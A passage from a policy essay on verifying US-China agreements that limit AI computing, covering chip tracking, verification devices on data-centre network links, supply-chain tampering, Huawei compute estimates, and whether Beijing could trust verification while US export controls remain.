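5. The facility releases only an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand, for example that the work matched the declaration and broke no rule.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand, regardless of the amount of traffic. The same arithmetic applies to counting chips.

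The owner needs to be sure that the device sends only hashes. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The verifier worries that the owner will smuggle results out in ordinary traffic. Internet packets contain some arbitrary numbers in which an owner could hide a message, so the device overwrites them with random ones. Each side contributes to the random numbers and commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the result. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the owner could encode a message in small delays.

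Of the four designs, this one best meets Beijing's objections. The rival gets fingerprints and short answers, and the confidential data stays in the monitored facility. The equipment cannot control the chips, but it sits in the path of the traffic, so a fault or sabotage could cut a data centre off from its customers until someone bypassed the equipment.

The technical gaps are larger than the political ones. AI models do not give the same answer every time, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an owner can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Forcing the software to give identical answers would stop most of this leak, and they cite DeepSeek's open-source code as evidence that a large model can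 run that way with little loss of speed.

Taps on the outer cables have a more basic gap, because they are meant to stop hidden results from leaving and do not directly stop hidden work inside. A secret training run might need no outside traffic for weeks, and its owner could wait to remove the finished model. To check a limit on training, inspectors would also need to tap the links between chips or account for each chip's time in some other way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest power meters and similar sensors, which could show whether the declared work adds up to the total that the site performed. Researchers have started to test the idea. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electrical current to an Nvidia H200, including recordings of training hidden in periods when the chip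 was supposedly just answering users.

The taps also work only if data has no other way out of the building. Somebody has to watch the doors, check the cables and listen for radio signals, so the design would be intrusive in some of the same ways as inspections.

Nobody has yet built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but their simulation handled only 39 megabits per second, and a typical data-centre link carries about 2,500 times as much. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that a determined state could get round such devices until the research is much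 further along.

### Who makes the equipment?

Each government would suspect the other of putting a back door in any processor it supplied. A Chinese official could object to Nvidia's secret firmware, and an American official would raise much the same objection to a device from Huawei. Publishing the design helps, but may not be enough. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, even though both standards were public.

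One answer is for both sides to design the equipment together from the start and justify every choice to each other, including any odd constant or extra connection. Aarne and Petrie think this would be especially useful for the sealed case, because physical security is a less mature science than cryptography, and engineers cannot prove a case secure the way they can prove some software correct.

If the two sides cannot work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device could require their outputs to match. A back door in one would then be useless without a matching one in the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the device might lock down when the outputs differ, but this creates a new problem for Beijing because Washington could stop a Chinese chip by making the American processor give a different output. A device that raised an alarm and let the chip keep running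 would be safer for both sides, though slower to stop a real violation.

A factory could depart from a joint design, so Aarne and Petrie want cameras and staff from each bloc in the factories, and random selection at several stages. Each customer would receive a random mixture of devices, so that an attacker could not steer a tampered batch to a chosen data centre. Examiners would also test perhaps one finished device in a thousand extensively, and image some of those in enough detail to compare the circuits with the design, a process that normally destroys the chip.

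If a factory tampered with 1,000 devices, a sample of one in a thousand would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If it tampered with about 3,000, the chance would be 95%. The method is quite good against a government that wants to run a large secret training project, which needs thousands of compromised chips, but nearly useless against a spy who wants to steal one model. Aarne and Petrie note that such a theft might take only one compromised device. The sample would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

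Examiners could also pick a device that has been altered and fail to detect the alteration. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) considers attacks that change the chemical doping of transistors, which an image of the circuit layout might not show. It reviews the available techniques and finds that none gives enough protection alone. It recommends several layers of checks, strictest for the most important chips and carried out by neutral bodies. Ansari would settle for equipment that reliably reveals tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, because no device can be expected to resist every attack by a state.

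Cankaya and colleagues avoid much of the problem with a design that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. China would use its own chips to check that only hashes leave, and the United States would use its own to compute them. Both sides would have to trust only simple optical parts that either can inspect. In return, Washington would have to accept Chinese processors inside or beside American data centres, and American security officials might find that as hard as the CAC would find the reverse.

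### When China runs Huawei chips

Nvidia has no firmware in Huawei's chips and cannot ping them. As China replaces Nvidia's products, Beijing's complaints about tracking by the seller therefore stop applying, and much of that tracking becomes impossible. Huawei's chips also mostly stay in China. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has put off a global launch because Chinese demand exceeds what it can make.

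With flexHEG, China would make both the chip and its case, so the Americans would become the suspicious side and would want to watch the production line. That would show them how many working chips Huawei gets from each wafer, which Beijing probably wants to keep secret. Taps are easier because they go on cables and do not depend on the make of chip. Repeating the work is harder because an exact match normally requires the same type of chip running the same software. The sealed facility for a Chinese data centre would need Huawei processors, and the Americans would have to surround them with their own taps or imitate them in software.

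Inspectors could still count chips, but they would need to adjust for each chip's performance. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C provides about 0.76 times as much compute as an Nvidia H100, and Nvidia's B200 about 2.5 times as much. If China used 910Cs and the United States used B200s, a limit of 100,000 chips each would therefore allow the United States more than three times as much compute.

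Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, used satellite images of cooling equipment to study the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest American site. Their 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, which is so wide that an agreement would need people to count the chips.

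The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is unlikely to close soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates in a longer report that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### One limit for unequal stocks

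Applying the same inspection rule to both sites would be lopsided because their stocks differ so much in size. If inspectors look for a 1% shortfall at each site, they could miss the equivalent of about 800 H100s at Horinger but more than 11,000 at Colossus 2. China could reasonably ask for the allowance to be the same number of H100-equivalents on both sides. To find a shortfall of 800 H100s at Colossus 2 with 95% probability, assuming similar chips throughout, inspectors would have to check about 4,200 chips instead of 299, which is more work but feasible.

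The limit itself matters much more than the inspection method, which can't correct a bad limit. Beijing would almost certainly refuse a freeze on each country's total compute, because it would preserve the American lead and stop China from carrying out its expansion plans. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects that the site will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

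A ceiling on the size of each training run would constrain the United States more than China. Among the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strict limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At full speed, China's Horinger would need about 143 days to reach 10^27, and the American Colossus 2 about ten. In practice both would take two or three times as long. China could still train a model up to the limit. The United States would have to give up the larger runs for which it built Colossus 2, so its biggest advantage would count for less than with no agreement.

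America's lead in compute would still matter under a ceiling on individual training runs. In the time Horinger took to train one model at the limit, Colossus 2 could train fourteen, or use the spare capacity to run experiments and serve customers. American companies would also keep any larger models trained before the agreement. Beijing might respond by asking for a ceiling on total compute that was the same for both countries and high enough for China to grow into. This would leave room for many more Huawei chips but stop American construction first. Washington would have as much reason to reject that as Beijing would have to reject a freeze, so a ceiling on individual training runs looks easier to start with.

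## Would Beijing believe in a separation while export controls remain?

Even if American and Chinese engineers agreed on a way to verify limits on AI, their governments would still have to negotiate while Washington was withholding its best chips from China. Beijing would probably doubt, with good reason, that verification was separate from technology denial. It might still accept verification in exchange for something it thought Washington could not easily take back.

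The case against separation has four premises:

1. Knowing where chips are helps a seller to withhold them.
2. American law uses the same tools for denial now.
3. Nobody can enforce a promise not to reuse the information later.
4. Many proposals for verifying AI agreements include export controls.

Even if all four are true, they show only that verification could help Washington deny China technology. An agreement might still benefit Beijing more than that denial would hurt it.

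### What a seller could learn from a register

US export controls depend on someone being able to check who holds a chip after its sale, whether it has passed through a third country and who uses it over a network. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to check any of this. A verification agreement could make some of these checks possible.

The clearest risk for China is that registering its chips could expose the people who smuggled them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give each member 120 days to register every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100s, including locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. China's list would presumably include many smuggled chips. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to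 a US Senate committee, cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Nvidia could match the serial numbers to its sales records, and American investigators could then trace the resellers. Beijing would have to choose between exposing Chinese companies' suppliers and signing a false declaration.

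Much of this information would come too late for an exporter to act on, though. An exporter can withhold a chip only before delivery, and the chips in a declared Chinese data centre have already arrived. To stop the next shipment, an American official needs to know what is happening in Malaysia or Singapore, which a register of Chinese sites would not show. Washington could also promise not to pursue the suppliers of declared chips.

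That answer works better for individual chips than for totals. A reliable count would show Washington how far its export controls had held China back, and the mix of chips would suggest which gaps in the controls to close first.

### Tools that already serve denial

Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, presents the Chip Security Act as one of several "interlocking and complementary" bills. It would address smuggling, and the others would cover direct sales to China, rented compute and chipmaking equipment. He does not discuss AI agreements, and nothing in the American measures suggests a main purpose other than denying China this technology.

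However, governments have used the same tool for hostile and cooperative purposes before. American and Soviet spy satellites helped both countries pick targets for a nuclear war and check compliance with the SALT I agreements of 1972, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Aarne and Petrie add a technical reason to expect that export controls and treaties will need different chip tools. A device that enforces one country's export controls can work even if foreign buyers distrust it, but a treaty needs a device that both sides trust, so renaming an American enforcement device would not make it suitable for a treaty.

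The satellite precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States and the Soviet Union did not buy their missiles from each other. China still buys or rents many of its best chips from American companies, so Washington could use information about China's computing to restrict that access, which it could not do with Soviet missiles.

American researchers also plan to learn from export enforcement, which Avellar and Grunewald call "an opportunity to test the mechanisms" that could later support AI agreements. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Knowing about such tricks would help treaty inspectors, but Beijing would see Americans perfect their methods against Chinese buyers and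 then propose them as a neutral safety measure.

### Can anyone enforce a promise about later use?

A government cannot unlearn what it finds out through an inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives examples of how much even modest reports could reveal. Successive summaries of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected country has to consider what a rival "may infer from stored data using tomorrow’s systems", as well as what the rival can work out today. A promise about how the information will be used would have to survive changes of president, and Washington reversed its policy on the H20 within a few months.

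No court can compel a great power to honor an arms control agreement. Governments mostly keep their promises because the other side could retaliate or leave. They can also collect less information, since nobody can reuse what never leaves the inspected site. Daley wants systems with what he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected side can check for itself what the system collected, kept and passed on.

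Neither answer is fully satisfactory. Daley says it is conjecture whether filterability would work against a state, and no treaty can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Beijing would also find it harder to retaliate. If the two governments exchanged lists of their data centres, Washington could use China's list to aim its export controls, but Beijing could not use the American list the same way, because American data centres do not depend on Huawei chips. Beijing could restrict rare earths, as it did in 2025, but that would put it in a wider trade war. The same duties would therefore give Washington more opportunity for abuse than Beijing. This premise is the hardest of the four to answer.

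### Proposals that combine inspections with export controls

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, University of Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement explicitly built on the existing US export controls and modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a chip registry, followed by random audits and then functions built into chips. It would reinforce the agency's own safeguards only in its last phase.

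*Keep the Future Human* (2023) likewise combines an international agency that monitors AI computation with export controls against countries that don't join. Scher and Thiergart list shared export controls among the tools for an agreement, but warn that it would be hard to stop a member from breaking the arrangement later.

| Proposal | Checks on compute | Rules for buying chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A register of clusters, inspections, and tracking of new chips from the factory | Members can normally buy chips; non-members normally cannot |
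| Belfield | Reports and audits under nationally enforced rules that an agency certifies | Countries need the certificate to import advanced chips |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Hardware reports its computation directly to an international agency | Members restrict sales of high-end hardware to non-members |
| Scher and Thiergart | A central register of chips, among many other options | Members could share a list of restricted countries, with licences from an international authority |

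Some organisations also support both American tracking and international agreements. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. To prepare for a treaty, they advise governments to start tracking chips now and keep advanced chip production in "a small group of countries", which they do not name. They also want a US government group to work on location verification. IAPS, the think tank that developed much of the case for timing checks, published Avellar and Grunewald's paper.

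The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act and, in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, described the paper as "a call to action". This is a weaker example because the strategy is mainly about deterrence and nonproliferation rather than a treaty.

People who fear uncontrolled AI have an obvious reason to want both fewer untracked chips and an international agreement, so the overlap isn't a sign of a hidden plan. But Yuyuan Tantian has already cited an American think tank's proposal as evidence of what Washington was doing, and this overlap would give it plenty more to cite.

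#### What the MIRI draft would give China

The draft treaty partly answers the objection. China and the United States would be the first two members of its governing council, which would act only by consensus. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, so Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's products much more freely than they can now. China would also help run the export controls, which would apply to countries that refused to join.

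The rules on making chips are less attractive to Beijing. Each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consent, which would depend on the risk that the buyer would divert the equipment or leave the treaty. The rule is formally equal, since China could also block new machines for American factories, but the United States and its partners already have the best ones. The draft would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips and into more powerful or efficient designs. Huawei could therefore remain behind Nvidia for as long as the treaty lasted.

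Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead in AI as one drawback of their proposed treaty. That is fair for AI models, because the treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. But the treaty would tend to preserve America's lead in chips.

The draft also lists remote deactivation as one possible way to enforce its rules. Washington could not order this alone, because the council needs consensus. But Scher and colleagues also mention, without adopting it, the stronger option of installing "mutual killswitches" that would let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. An official at the CAC could quote that sentence accurately and still make it sound alarming.

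### The case for separation

**Mutual duties** would remove the most obvious sign that an agreement was meant to deny China technology. Daley imagines one in which China and the United States must declare any training run above a certain size before it starts, with no cap on size. American companies have far more compute, so Beijing might learn more from the declarations than Washington would. Daley doubts that the leading country would go along with this if its leaders thought a lead in AI would become permanent, because they would then have little reason to warn their rival.

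The information could also be too narrow to help an export official much. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests checking claims such as that a group of chips is only running finished models, while keeping the models and customers' data secret. Amodo, an engineering firm building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200s, has a commercial interest in the idea, but others want the tools too. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development.

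**Chinese-made chips** would weaken the case against separation as they replaced American ones. Washington cannot withhold chips that Huawei makes in China, but it can still try to withhold the chipmaking machines that Huawei's suppliers need, which Feith thinks may be the most important export control issue. If American inspectors tracked Chinese chips from the factory, they would learn which machines were holding production back. Making its own chips would therefore fully protect China only if it also made its own equipment. Chinese chips are also far from replacing Nvidia's because Huawei can make so few.

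**Trading verification for access** would openly link verification to export controls. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections, and the treaty promises them the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. In a similar agreement on AI, China would open data centres to inspection and receive chips. Beijing would have to believe that Washington would keep supplying the chips as long as China complied, but not that Washington had lost interest in restricting them.

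### More exports or more dependence?

American supporters of tracking already promise a version of this trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that BIS must now either restrict exports widely, which drives foreign buyers to Chinese products, or approve more exports and let smugglers divert them. It says American companies could safely sell more chips if BIS could check where the chips were.

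This argument is plausible for countries such as Malaysia. Aarne and Petrie note that Washington has restricted chip sales to several countries because it fears the chips will end up in Chinese hands, and that many buyers there would like a way to prove they are complying. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, favours using chips to make deals with "geopolitical swing states" while doing more to stop smuggling to China.

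The promise is not meant for China. The Action Fund says every chip sold to an adversary means one fewer for American companies, and it wants other countries to buy American chips "instead of inferior Chinese alternatives". If tracking worked as advertised, it would make it harder for Chinese companies to get American chips and for Huawei to find customers abroad. The Action Fund concludes that the bill "ensures we keep that control".

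Beijing could reasonably suspect that an offer to China would have the same purpose. AI chips normally last only a few years, so a country that relies on imports has to keep buying them. With each purchase, its engineers also write more software for Nvidia's platform. After ten years of monitored access, China might have more compute but be less able to refuse the next American demand. Chipmaking equipment would be different, because a factory can produce chips for many years. Scher and colleagues would restrict equipment more tightly than chips for this reason, which also gives Beijing a reason to prefer equipment.

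Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the dependence more bluntly in a 2024 essay. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes his proposal that a coalition of democracies isolate its worst adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The bargain included giving up competition with democracies. A Chinese official who read this would want to know whether accepting inspectors was the first step in that bargain.

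An offer would resemble dependence less if Washington delivered a large batch of chips at the start, used chips without a remote lock and included some equipment. The equipment would be the most convincing part and probably the hardest to get through Congress.

It is also unclear how much Beijing would concede in exchange for chips. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of shortages, according to Feith, yet the government restricted purchases of the H200. He suggests that some officials may want to force companies to use Huawei chips, while others may be waiting for better American chips or already getting them by other routes. Access would clearly tempt Chinese AI companies, but the government would decide whether to admit inspectors.

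### Are export controls a good bargaining chip?

Feith thinks export controls are working because Chinese companies complain of shortages and go to great lengths to smuggle chips. If he is right, Washington could offer Beijing a valuable concession by easing the controls, but he recommends tightening them to preserve America's lead. Analysts who value the controls most are often the least willing to give them up, and Beijing has no reason to make concessions in return for relief that Washington will not offer.

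Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that export controls are worth so much. It argues that smuggling is widespread, developers can get better results from the same hardware, and countries also gain from spreading smaller models through their economies. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". If so, Washington should presumably trade the controls soon, before they lose more value, although Chatham House does not propose exchanging them for verification.

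The same trend would weaken compute verification. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 10^24 in a little over four years. If chips stop being a good chokepoint for export controls, tracking them will also become less useful for verifying a treaty.

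### Which concession should come first?

**Easing controls first** would test whether they are the real obstacle to agreeing on verification with Beijing. The Cairo Review suggests relaxing some controls on hardware for inference (running finished models) to build confidence. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* also warns against "unmitigated confrontation", because both countries face catastrophic risks from AI. But Washington could not recall the chips if Beijing then refused to discuss verification. Washington charged a fee for the H200 and does not seem to have asked for verification in return, so that decision is not a fair precedent.

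**Verification first** would be safer for the United States. Scher and colleagues sketch an illustrative path of this kind. It starts with joint declarations and limited information about chips. In the second stage, the two governments would confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of data centres and announce very large training runs in advance. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking chip use. The treaty would take effect in the fourth.

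Freer trade in chips comes with the treaty, so China would have to reveal its data centres two stages before it could expect easier access to American chips. Until then, it could rely only on goodwill.

This order also makes violations harder to punish. Daley suggests the penalties could include suspending market access. But Washington cannot threaten to suspend sales it already forbids, so this penalty could deter China only if it already had some access.

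The two governments have so far chosen to keep talks on AI safety separate from export controls. The understanding on military AI that Washington announced after the Shenzhen summit shows that the leaders can discuss safety while Washington is tightening its chip rules. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Neither side has to verify the other's compliance, which makes it easy to keep the two issues separate.

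Daley writes that in the early 1960s, Moscow and Washington could not agree on how many inspections a year should verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. Moscow offered three and Washington wanted seven. They gave up and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Daley also says that disputes over export controls were one reason the talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention failed.

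Joint technical tests, held in separate talks, would probably be the most promising first step, because engineers can test equipment on a few racks of chips without learning anything about either country's real data centres. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, though it took two decades, and Daley wants much faster cycles for AI. The governments could then trade declarations for chips in small steps, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped. For example, Washington might license a fixed number of chips each time both sides opened another pair of sites.

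Beijing might still prefer to use rare earths as leverage. As Feith complains, Washington shelved its blacklist rule for affiliated companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate, and China did not have to allow data centre inspections in return.

### How to tell Beijing's motives apart

Some Americans suspect that China would use an agreement to catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in advanced models and hardware, and that it benefits from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. NIPP also rejects counting and capping AI as if it were a class of weapons.

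| Beijing's main aim | If Washington offers jointly built verification equipment but keeps its controls | If Washington eases its controls without asking for checks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out spies and remote switches | Sends engineers to examine the design and help build it | Buys chips that it can inspect, and keeps others out of sensitive sites |
| End technology denial | Refuses, or asks for chips first | Buys more and becomes readier to discuss limits |
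| Become self-sufficient | Asks whether the agreement leaves room for Huawei to grow | Restricts purchases even when the terms are good |
| Gain leverage in trade talks | Accepts or refuses according to the state of the talks | Drops its complaints until the next dispute |
| Slow the United States | Supports limits on American training but resists checks in China | Buys as much as it can and offers no limits in return |

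Beijing's restrictions on the H200 best fit the aim of self-sufficiency, but they would also make sense if it was holding out for a better chip. China's policy documents count somewhat against NIPP's view. A government that mainly wanted to slow the United States would have good reason to propose limits on large training runs, but the main Chinese documents contain no such proposal. Xi's September call for safeguards, which Trump resisted, fits NIPP's view a little better, although it did not include a limit on compute.

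An offer of joint tests while the controls remained would reveal more about Beijing's position than another round of chip sales. The tests would cost little and would not threaten Huawei's market. If Chinese engineers took part, Beijing could hardly be requiring an end to the controls before any work on verification. If Beijing refused but changed its mind after Washington relaxed the controls, they would look like the real obstacle. If it still refused after several such concessions, it would be more likely that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency or wished to avoid inspection.

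Beijing can test Washington's intentions in much the same way. A government that wanted only to deny China technology would demand checks on chips abroad but refuse them at home. The Chip Security Act so far covers only exported chips.
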